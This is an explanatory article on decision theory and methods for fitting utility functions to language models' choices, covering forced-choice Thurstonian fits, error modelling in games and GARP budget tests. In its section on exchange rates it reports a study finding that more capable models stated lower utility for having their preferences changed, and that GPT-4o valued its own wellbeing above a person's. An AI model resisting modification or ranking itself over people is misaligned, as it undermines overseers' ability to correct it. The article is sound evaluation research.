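# Stable preferences and utility maximisation in the evaluation of AI agents

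## What it means to give an agent a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, always giving a higher number to the outcome an agent prefers. The idea comes from decision theory, in which economists and philosophers study the reasoning behind choices, usually those of people. Researchers who evaluate AI systems apply the idea by asking a system to choose between outcomes, inferring a ranking from its answers, and treating that ranking as a summary of what the system will choose.

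An evaluator can find out what a system is able to do by setting it tasks, but *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger also depends on the system's propensities, meaning the goals and values that guide how it uses its abilities. Evaluators can't test every situation in which a deployed system will have to choose. A fixed ranking of outcomes would let them predict the choices they haven't tested. If an agent really has a ranking of 100 outcomes, that ranking determines all 4,950 choices between two of them, including the thousands that no evaluator has tested.

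### From a ranking to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y if it ranks x at least as high as y. If it also ranks y at least as high as x, it is indifferent between them. Otherwise, it strictly prefers x, which is what "prefers" means in ordinary speech.

An agent's pairwise comparisons of outcomes form a preference ordering if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z, and likewise for weak preference.

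Completeness is easy to overlook because being unable to compare two options looks much like being indifferent between them. A person may be unable to say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, without ranking the two as equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of preference gap: those that more thought or information would close in exactly one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing will close.

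*Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday city who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we assign 3 to Cardiff, 2 to Bangkok and 1 to Amsterdam, the traveller chooses the city with the higher number from any pair. The numbers 100, 7 and −4 would work equally well, because only their order matters. Decision theorists call a function that assigns such numbers an ordinal utility function. For a finite set of outcomes, one exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

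If the traveller still prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but now prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, no utility function can represent these preferences. It would need u(Cardiff) > u(Bangkok) > u(Amsterdam) > u(Cardiff), which would make Cardiff's number larger than itself. The preferences are also useless for choosing a holiday when all three cities are on offer, because whichever city the traveller picks, they prefer another.

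Cycles like this can arise even when a buyer is careful. Suppose the buyer compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks, because a different feature stands out in each pair. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others see no reason why preferences formed this way should be transitive. John Broome answers that the value of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the buyer sees the car, the description of the option should include that change. This removes the cycle but makes behaviour harder to predict, because "car A seen next to car C" is now a separate outcome, and we cannot infer what the buyer will do with it from what they did with "car A seen next to car B".

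### Gambles and expected utility

An agent usually chooses an act that could have several outcomes, rather than choosing an outcome directly. Ordinal numbers can't be averaged to compare such acts, because they only show how the outcomes rank. For example, a fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. But replacing the 5 with 10 would leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged and raise the second gamble's average to 5, making it higher than the first.

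Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got round this by using gambles to measure utility. Suppose we offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, which for this lottery is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the act with the largest such sum.

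These numbers represent more than the order of preference. Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's on any permissible scale, so if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. But the zero and the unit are still arbitrary, and they are set separately for each agent. Two travellers can have identical utility functions even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. So an evaluator who finds that one AI model assigns an outcome 0.9 and another assigns it 0.6 cannot conclude that the first model has a stronger preference for it.

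Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has a function of this kind if and only if its preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and meet two more conditions. The first is continuity, which means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. The second is independence, which means that mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options does not reverse the preference between them.

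People readily violate independence, as the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s. One version of his puzzle has two choices. The first is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people take the latter. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options. Taking the certain money implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the other choice implies the reverse. Someone who makes both choices may still rank every gamble without gaps or cycles, but no expected-utility function fits their choices. Evidence that an AI agent's choices among sure outcomes never cycle therefore does not show that it maximises expected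 utility.

### Stated and revealed preference

An observer can assess an agent's ranking through its stated or revealed preferences. A stated preference is what the agent says it prefers when asked. A revealed preference is one the observer infers from the agent's choices.

Revealed preference began as an attempt to remove psychology from economics. Earlier economists had mostly taken utility to be a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it accurately, and used rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference by choice alone. In the simplest version, x is at least as good as y for an agent if the agent has chosen x from some set that also contained y. Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's approach, and *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*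 (Hands, 2014) describes revealed preference as a broad framework that includes several quite different theories.

If preference is defined by choice, completeness holds automatically whenever an agent has to pick something, because any pick counts as a preference. Someone who cannot rank the pyramids against the panda, and picks one because the questioner insists, still counts as preferring it.

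Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so an observer needs to know what an agent believed to infer its preferences from its choices. For example, an AI agent that deletes a folder may prefer a tidy disk to keeping the files, or it may have mistaken the folder for a spare copy.

Asking an agent what it prefers avoids some of these problems, but the evaluator then has to decide how to interpret the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives two readings. An answer can count as one more piece of behaviour, or as a report by an agent with privileged access to its own mind. Mazeika and colleagues rely mainly on stated preferences, and for an evaluator who does the same with an AI system, the first reading is safer because it assumes nothing about what the system can observe in itself. On that reading, though, the answers are evidence of how the system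 responds to questions, and the evaluator still has to check whether it acts in line with them.

### What a language-model agent is

The AI agents that evaluators describe in this way are mostly language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools (a browser, a file system, a program that runs code), give it a written goal and run it in a loop. The model produces an instruction, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model processes next.

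Each answer is a sample from a distribution. If a model has a 0.7 probability of answering "A" and a 0.3 probability of answering "B", an evaluator who asks once has a three in ten chance of recording the less likely answer as the preference. Developers can remove most of this variation by having the software always take the most probable token, but then a probability of 0.7 produces the same answer as one of 0.99. Mazeika and colleagues instead ask repeatedly, with the two options in both orders, and record how often the model picks x over y.

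How often a model picks one option over another is different from a preference as defined above, and it can mislead. Suppose a model answers according to the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but the model picks A over B in two thirds of cases, and likewise B over C and C over A, so its majority answers form a cycle. (The same arithmetic produces Condorcet's paradox in voting.) From the frequencies alone, an evaluator could not tell whether the model has one intransitive set of preferences or switches between three transitive rankings.

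### Representing, predicting and motivating

"This agent has a utility function" can mean that a function represents the agent's past choices, that it predicts the agent's future choices, or that it describes what motivates the agent. Evaluators tend to treat these as one claim, although each needs its own evidence.

A system that always picks the option with the longer description makes complete and transitive choices, and its utility function is the number of characters in the description. This function represents every choice the system has made, and an evaluator can use it to predict new ones without error as long as each outcome keeps its description. But the system ranks outcomes only by the length of their descriptions, so shortening a few sentences would change the ranking. Someone who saw only the ranking might well conclude, wrongly, that the system cares about the outcomes at the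 top.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue against philosophers who use theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's to define belief and desire. They observe that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but this does not make it a human teller. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes, an expected-utility maximiser, waking up with Moriarty's beliefs and desires while somehow keeping his own preferences. The theorem assigns him the same utility function as before, although that function no longer describes what he desires. A representation theorem establishes only that the agent's preferences match those of some possible expected-utility maximiser.

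Describing an agent as maximising utility can also be uninformative, because a broad enough notion of utility fits any behaviour. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. A defender of utility maximisation can say that these people get a special satisfaction from a good bargain and so maximise utility after all. Meacham and Weisberg reply that utility defined to include every impulse and habit is only what remains of preference after subtracting belief.

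Some philosophers think the gap between predicting and motivating is narrower than this suggests. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, so a machine without such states can at most behave as if it had preferences. Functionalists identify preferences by the role they play in producing behaviour. Don Ross, for example, counts revealed preferences as real if they are "nonredundantly relevant to explanation and prediction". That is a reasonable standard for AI agents, because evaluators can apply it without first settling whether a machine has a mind. The ranking of outcomes in the case of the longer descriptions fails this standard, because a rule about text length explains the same choices and still predicts the agent's choices after the evaluator rewrites the options. To support a claim about motives, then, an evaluator has to vary the factors that a rival explanation relies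 on and check whether the ranking stays the same.

### Kinds of stability

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its preference ranking assumes that the ranking stays the same between the test and the event being predicted. The definitions of completeness and transitivity do not include this assumption. "Stable" can mean several things, and an agent's preferences can be stable in one sense but not in others.

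Stability across repeats means that an agent gives the same answer whenever it is asked a question in the same words. Language models sample their outputs, so their answers often vary a little. Evaluators can address this by asking each question more times and reporting how often each answer occurs.

Asking the same question more times does not improve stability across wordings, where the options stay the same but the phrasing, order or answer labels change. The system that chooses by length is perfectly consistent when a question is repeated, but very unstable when it is reworded.

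A model's preferences are stable across contexts if they stay the same when the model has a different role, the developer gives it different standing instructions, an earlier exchange covered another subject, or a real task replaces a questionnaire. Some psychologists hold that people construct many of their preferences when asked, under the influence of the setting. If language models do the same, there is no single underlying ranking that their answers in different contexts measure with error. A model under two different sets of instructions may also be best described as two agents, each with its own preference ordering.

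Stability over time is another separate property, and it is easy to confuse with transitivity. An agent that picks A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday may have cyclic preferences, or it may instead have had a sound ranking that changed midweek. Such a change is not irrational, and people's preferences also shift with habit, imitation and new beliefs, but it means that a utility function fitted on Monday is out of date by Wednesday. In a language-model agent, these shifts have two main sources. Developers retrain the model or replace it, and the text it works from keeps growing during a long task, so that by the hundredth step it is choosing in a context that no questionnaire included.

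## Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Because a language model's answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues estimate the ranking that best explains thousands of its comparisons. They treat a good fit as evidence that the model has values. They applied the method to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Collecting the answers

The method starts from 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some outcomes happen to the model ("You receive a kayak"), and others happen to the world (a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike, citizenship for a group of AIs in Japan). Each prompt presents two outcomes as Option A and Option B, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice because neither permitted answer can express indifference or an inability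 to compare the two.

The researchers ask each question 20 times, ten with the two outcomes in each order, and record the share of answers that pick each outcome. The question doesn't describe the rest of the world, so the model has to make assumptions about it. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may put little value on the outcome "cancer has been cured". Different assumptions can therefore give two models different utilities, although the researchers report little distortion from this in practice.

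Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about each one 20 times would require about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues ask about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7%, and choose most of them adaptively. They first compare every outcome with two others picked at random and fit provisional utilities. They then pick a batch of pairs with similar provisional utilities whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons, ask about those, refit, and repeat. They favour pairs with similar utilities because the order of the two outcomes is still uncertain, and a choice between $500,000 and an asteroid strike would teach them almost nothing. They test the final fit on a separate set of randomly drawn pairs.

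### The Thurstonian model

The researchers turn the recorded shares into utilities with a model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The curve for outcome x has a mean μx, its typical utility, and a variance σx², which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. In the model, each answer compares one draw from each of the two outcomes' curves, and the outcome with the higher draw is chosen.

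If the two draws are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The chance of picking x is the chance that this difference is above zero:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here x ≻ y means the model picks x over y, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The square root of 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, so the chance of picking x is Φ(1), or about 84%. If both variances were 2, the same gap between the means would give Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

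If another outcome, z, has a mean of −1 and a variance of 0.5, the formula gives y an 84% chance of being chosen over z. It gives x a 98% chance against z, even if nobody has asked about that pair. Answers on 7% of the pairs can therefore yield predictions for the rest. Chess ratings similarly use past results to predict games between players who have never met. A computer adjusts 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, until the predicted shares are as close as possible to the recorded ones.

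The formula gives x a better than even chance exactly when μx is above μy, so the predicted majorities never form a cycle. If a model's majority answers form a cycle, no choice of means and variances can reproduce them all, and the cycle shows up as error in the fit.

The fitted utilities measure how reliably a model picks an outcome, not how strongly the model prefers it. Nearly any model will pick $11 over $10 in all 20 answers, and will also pick $1 million over $10 in all 20. Because these results are identical, the fit can assign different utilities to $11 and $1 million only by using comparisons with other outcomes.

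### How well the utilities fit

Mazeika and colleagues use scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects, as a rough measure of capability. Models with higher scores answer more decisively and produce fewer cycles, and a utility function fits their choices better. They report that the probability of finding a cycle among three outcomes drops below 1% in the largest models, but their figure for GPT-4o is about 2.5% (reported as a base-10 logarithm, −1.61).

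The fitted utilities predict GPT-4o's majority answer on 92.0% of the held-out pairs, against 50.3% for a baseline that answers at random. On average, GPT-4o gives its more common answer to a pair 90.3% of the time. The baseline scores 58.7% on that measure rather than 50%, because 20 random answers seldom split evenly.

Beating random answers is easy, though, and the system that always picks the longer description would fit almost perfectly. The held-out pairs are also easier than many of the choices evaluators worry about. GPT-4o favours one option by a wide margin in most pairs, so much of the 92% probably comes from comparisons like a kayak against an asteroid strike, and accuracy on close calls is likely to be lower.

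The researchers also fit utilities to gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compare each gamble's fitted utility with the expected utility calculated from its outcomes. The gap shrinks as models become more capable, even for gambles with unstated odds, such as the result of a coming election. This is better evidence for expected utility than any number of consistent choices between sure outcomes. But a small average gap does not rule out reversals like the one Allais described, which can depend on a difference of one percentage point in probability.

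The researchers also trained linear probes on several open models to predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity that its description produces. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of that activity. The probes did little better than chance on small models, but on larger ones they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. So larger models do carry information about the ranking, but a probe can't show that they use it when they choose, because it could probably also recover features that may not affect the choice, such as the length of the description.

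The most direct test of whether utilities guide behaviour uses open-ended questions, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The model answers in free text, and the researchers check whether it names the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models do so more than 60% of the time. If there are ten paintings to choose from, a random pick would succeed 10% of the time, so the utilities are more than a product of the A-or-B format.

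Mazeika and colleagues conclude from results like these that utility maximisation shapes what AI systems produce. Critics reply that the experiments show only that models answer simple questions consistently. A model that names a painting is still just stating a preference, since no painting burns if it names a different one. A defender can say that a language model acts only by producing text, so answering a question about what to do is as close as it can come to acting. However, an agent with tools produces text that deletes files or sends money, and its instructions and earlier steps in the task also influence its choice. The critics are right that a model can give matching answers to two kinds of question without acting in line with them. Experiments in which the model's choice has consequences are a better test.

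### From utilities to exchange rates

The paper's most striking results are exchange rates between lives. The researchers ask about different quantities of a good, such as lives in a given country, and fit a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities, where N is the quantity and a and b are constants for that good. Quantities of two goods are treated as equivalent when their curves give the same utility. By this method, roughly ten lives in the United States are equivalent to one in Japan for GPT-4o, and its own wellbeing has a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny ranking lives by nationality when asked directly.

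The logarithm makes these ratios very sensitive to the fitted parameters. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, and their constants b differ by g, then one life in the favoured country trades for e^(g/a) lives in the other. A ratio of ten requires a gap of about 2.3 times the slope. With a slope of 1, that gap is large, since the fitted utilities mostly lie between −3 and 3, but with a slope of 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough. The slope is small when the model's answers respond weakly to the number of lives, and a slight preference between countries can then produce an extreme exchange rate. A graded-outcome test, which varies only the amount, can check for this weak response.

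An exchange rate also assumes that enough of one good makes up for losing another. The researchers concede that absolute moral prohibitions fit this scheme badly, because a utility function could represent them only with infinite values.

The same fits suggest that larger models have more similar utilities and are less willing to have them changed. To measure this unwillingness, the researchers described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and fitted utilities to those descriptions too. More capable models tended to give lower utilities to larger reversals. This finding concerns stated preferences, and the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist modification.

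Llama-3.1-8B was also trained further to change its utilities, using the votes of a simulated assembly of US citizens played by a larger language model. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions outside the training set, but the share of its open-ended answers that named the top-ranked option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The training clearly changed the model's A-or-B answers. It is much less clear that it changed anything else, because the model's open-ended answers matched its fitted utilities only about a third of the time before the training.

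### Answers that depend on position

Suppose a model answers "A" to every question. It picks x in all ten questions that list x first and in none of the ten that list x second, so it picks x 50% of the time. A model that picks at random would pick x about as often, and so might a model that cannot compare the two outcomes. Once the evaluator averages over the two orders, all three models look indifferent between the outcomes.

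Mazeika and colleagues found this habit in real models. On pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B", whichever outcome has that letter. The researchers argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when the question doesn't allow it to. In their main example, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It picks the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000, and the car in both orders when it is $1,000. They also found that, across many models, utilities fitted to averaged answers predict held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

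This evidence shows that a position habit can exist alongside a real preference, but not that the habit expresses indifference, because a plain bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern. Such a bias works like a fixed bonus added to the utility of whichever outcome comes first. It decides the answer when the two utilities are close, but not when they are far apart.

The Thurstonian formula shows the effect of averaging when a model has this bias. In the earlier example, x has a scaled advantage of 1 over y, and an unbiased model picks x 84% of the time. If the first option gets a bonus of 2, the model picks x in Φ(1 + 2), or 99.9%, of its answers when x comes first, and in Φ(1 − 2), or 16%, when x comes second. The average is 58%, so a fairly clear preference looks close to indifference. Averaging still correctly puts x ahead of y, but it shrinks the gaps between outcomes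 that exchange rates depend on, especially the small ones.

An evaluator could learn more by changing the sums in smaller steps. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $3,500, that would suggest a position bias or a gap in its ranking. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to distinguish these explanations from exact indifference.

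### Separating error from preference

An evaluator can estimate a bias together with the preferences instead of averaging it away. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this with games instead of A-or-B pairs. A language model plays with a scripted partner, and each receives ten tokens a round. In one game they can contribute to a public good, in another they can pay to avert a shared loss, and in a third they draw on a common resource that may collapse. The fitted utility function weights the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and an environmental score.

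The Thurstonian model can represent inconsistency only through its variances. Abels and colleagues model several sources of error separately. Decision precision measures how closely choices follow utility. A lapse is a random choice made regardless of utility. A repetition bias is a bonus or penalty for the action the AI model took last time, and a bonus for the first option would have the same mathematical form. Two more terms allow for an AI model that considers only the current round or gives later rounds less weight.

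Low precision and lapses both make a model inconsistent, but they produce different patterns of errors. If a model choosing between two actions lapses 10% of the time, half of those lapses pick the worse action, so it chooses that action at least 5% of the time however bad it is. Low precision produces many errors between nearly equal actions and hardly any when one action is far better. An evaluator who includes some very lopsided choices can estimate the lapse rate from the errors on those choices and attribute the extra errors on close choices to low precision. Repeated answers also help, so the researchers ran 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times for every model and set of instructions.

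It can be hard to tell why a model contributes little to the public good. It may put little weight on its partner's payoff, or it may have failed to look ahead. The estimation method assigns a probability to each explanation. But its starting assumptions treat near-optimal play as more likely, so when a model's choices could reflect either an unusual preference or a mistake, the method gives the preference a higher probability. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from mistakes.

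The later study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which are newer than the 23 models in the earlier study. Each model played the games and also completed 15 sets of one-off economic choices. Utilities fitted to the one-off choices give the partner's payoff about as much weight as the model's own, while utilities fitted to the games give it almost none. The models also earned more for themselves in the final round than the one-off choices predicted. Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because the final round has no later rounds to plan for. The games don't repeat the A-or-B experiment, so they don't test its finding that larger models fit a utility function better. The results do show that the same model can have two different fitted utility functions even after the evaluator has allowed for error.

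The researchers gave the models written instructions about what to value. Fitting preferences and errors together predicted held-out choices better than assuming that the models acted optimally on those instructions, and better than fitting preferences with almost no allowance for error. The estimated weights still depended on the game. When told to value only the environment, the models had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the shared-loss game and 0.42 in the common-resource game. One possible reason is that restraint in the common-resource game can both protect the environment and raise the model's own earnings, so the same choice fits either motive.

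## Testing consistency with budget choices

A utility function can fit an agent's choices badly because the agent is inconsistent, or because the researchers assumed the wrong kind of function. The methods of Mazeika, Abels and their colleagues each assume a particular kind, but economists have a test that assumes much less. They give an agent a series of budgets to spend and check whether any utility function could explain what it buys.

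### How purchases contradict each other

Suppose an agent has 10 to spend on tea and coffee. When a unit of tea costs 1 and a unit of coffee costs 2, it buys 2 units of tea and 4 of coffee, or (2,4). When the prices swap, it buys (4,2). Each bundle costs 10 when the agent buys it and would cost 8 at the other prices. So each time, the agent could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left over. It buys more of whichever drink is more expensive, and no fixed taste for tea and coffee can explain both purchases.

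Economists say that bundle x is directly revealed preferred to bundle y if the agent bought x when it could have afforded y. Revealed preference also extends along chains, so if x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z, even if the agent could not have afforded z when it bought x. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the agent never buys y when x costs less than y. The tea and coffee purchases break this rule in both directions.

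If x and y cost the same, an agent that buys y may be indifferent between them. If x costs less, indifference can't explain the purchase, because the agent could have bought x and spent the change on a little more of something. This reasoning assumes that the agent always prefers a little more of something. Without that assumption, an agent indifferent between all bundles could buy anything without contradicting itself. The assumption is reasonable for people spending their own money, but less obviously true of a language model dividing points between meat and tomatoes, because the model doesn't consume the food it chooses.

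In 1967 Sidney Afriat proved that data of this kind fit utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy GARP. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the modern version of the theorem. If a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the quantity of each good explains all of them. It is also then possible to find a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

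uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of purchase t, λₜ is the value to the agent of one more unit of money at that point, and pₜ·xₛ is the cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t. A computer can quickly check whether any values of uₜ and λₜ satisfy the inequalities. For the tea and coffee purchases, the inequalities require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Since λ₁ and λ₂ must be positive, each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

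### Scoring the contradictions

GARP is pass or fail, so one slip in a hundred purchases counts the same as complete disorder. Most researchers therefore also report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. To calculate it, they count x as revealed preferred to y only if y would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent on x. Lowering e removes comparisons, which can remove contradictions. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e, between 0 and 1, at which no contradiction remains. In the tea and coffee case, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10. The contradiction remains whenever e is above 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8.

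The money pump index measures how much money a trader could make from the contradiction, as a share of what the agent spends. A trader who knew the agent's habits could buy (4,2) for 8 at the first prices and (2,4) for 8 at the second, then sell each bundle to the agent for 10 at the other prices. The trader gains 4 and the agent spends 20, so the index is 4/20, or 0.2.

The two measures agree here (0.2 is also the CCEI's shortfall from 1) only because both halves of the contradiction are the same size. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example in which they differ. With its figures scaled up tenfold, an agent spends 10 on each of two occasions, each time passing up the bundle it buys on the other, which would have cost 5 on the first occasion and 8 on the second. Removing either comparison ends the contradiction, and the CCEI depends only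 on the one that is easier to remove, so it is again 0.8. But a trader could buy the two bundles for 13 and sell them to the agent for 20, so the money pump index is 7/20, or 0.35.

A CCEI of 0.8 means that some utility function exists for which the agent never passed up a better bundle costing less than 80% of what it spent. Researchers often read it as meaning that the agent wastes 20% of its money. Echenique objects that waste means the agent could have got the same benefit for less, and if no utility function fits the choices, it is unclear what "the same benefit" would be.

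Echenique also shows that the CCEI can be a poor way to compare agents. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two rankings. Alice uses one of them in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both score 0.8, because the index depends on how much the two rankings conflict, not on how often the shopper switches. An evaluator would want to know whether an AI agent mostly keeps to one ranking, like Alice, or alternates, like Bob. In another example, the agent whose two rankings are further apart gets the higher CCEI, and he notes that the money pump index has the same weakness. There is also no natural pass mark. Hal Varian, who developed much of the theory, suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because statisticians like the number.

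An agent can have a CCEI of 1 and still violate GARP. Suppose the tea and coffee buyer has 11 to spend on the second occasion and buys (4,3). At the first prices that bundle would have cost exactly 10, the whole of the first budget, so any e below 1 removes the comparison and the CCEI is 1. The money pump index is 3/21, or about 0.14. Andrews proves that such ties are vanishingly unlikely when prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and the agent always spends its whole budget. An evaluator who uses round prices should report the GARP result alongside the CCEI.

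### How often random choices would pass

A pass means little if an agent choosing at random would usually pass too. The test's statistical power against random choice is the share of random choosers that fail it. This power is low for the two budgets of 10 in the tea and coffee example. A random chooser contradicts itself only if it buys less than 3⅓ units of tea when tea is cheap and less than 3⅓ units of coffee when coffee is cheap. It can buy up to 10 units of whichever is cheap, so each event has a one in three chance, and the chooser fails the test one time in nine.

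More budgets make the test much harder to pass by luck. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, used 25 budgets with random prices, and 99.9% of their simulated random choosers failed. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each task it divided 100 points between two goods. The goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set of 25 tasks 100 times, and between 81 and 95 of the runs in each domain satisfied GARP exactly. They also gave the tasks to 347 people in the United States. The average CCEIs were:

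| Domain | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Payments to self and other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the reworded version, the prompt gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". The budgets were the same, but GPT-3.5's scores fell sharply. They also fell when it had to pick from a list of 11 bundles. People's scores dropped too, but by less. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its scores can't be used to judge current models. But the experiment shows that an average of 0.997 can depend on how the prompt states prices.

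A test with high power against random choice can still miss an agent that switches between rankings. Echenique describes an agent with two rankings that scores 0.2 on one pair of budgets and passes on another. Random choosers would fail equally often on both pairs, because the second pair has the same prices attached to different goods. An evaluator worried about unstable preferences should also simulate agents that switch rankings and check how often the test detects them with the chosen budgets.

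### Moral choices

Seror (2025) adapted the test to moral views in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asking 39 models to rate five statements from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose from 100 combinations of ratings. A linear constraint acted as a budget, so moving one rating in a given direction limited how far the others could move. The "prices" set these trade-offs and changed each round.

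The published CCEIs range from 0.17 to 0.42, far below GPT-3.5's scores on shopping tasks. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, though, because each list of 100 was a random sample and might leave out the combination that a perfectly consistent model would choose. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 sets of random picks from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of the random sets. About two would be expected to do so by luck, so this is some evidence of consistent moral preferences.

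It is weak evidence, however. For each of the five models at the bottom of the table, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, more than 96% of the random sets scored as high or higher. Some habits can evidently push a model's score well below chance, and others may push it above chance without amounting to a moral view. Several models chose "Option 1" throughout, which is equivalent to choosing at random because the lists were random. A Mistral model explained one of its picks as "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences".

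### What a perfect score leaves open

Andrews argues that tests based on results like Afriat's have an advantage over an ordinary benchmark, which checks a few properties of rational choice and may miss others. Because GARP is necessary and sufficient, a model that satisfies it has passed every test of utility maximisation that anyone could run on the same choices, though further choices could still expose a contradiction. Andrews would also hold the model's assigned role fixed within each test, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles should be consistent with each other. He separately cites Wen's finding that assigning expert roles makes models less likely to comply with GARP.

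Andrews proposes using scores like the CCEI in training, with a penalty for contradictions, but warns that a model could satisfy every axiom while pursuing a terrible goal. Training away the contradictions would ensure that the model's choices fit some utility function, but would not determine which one.

The GPT-3.5 results illustrate how hard it can be to identify the objective. Chen and colleagues estimated a utility function for each domain, with parameters for the weight on one of the goods and for curvature, which determines how strongly purchases respond to price. People's weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 across the domains, and their curvatures from 0.33 to 0.98. GPT-3.5's weights were all between 0.50 and 0.52, and its curvatures between 0.46 and 0.52, so it traded its own payments against a stranger's on almost the same terms as meat against tomatoes.

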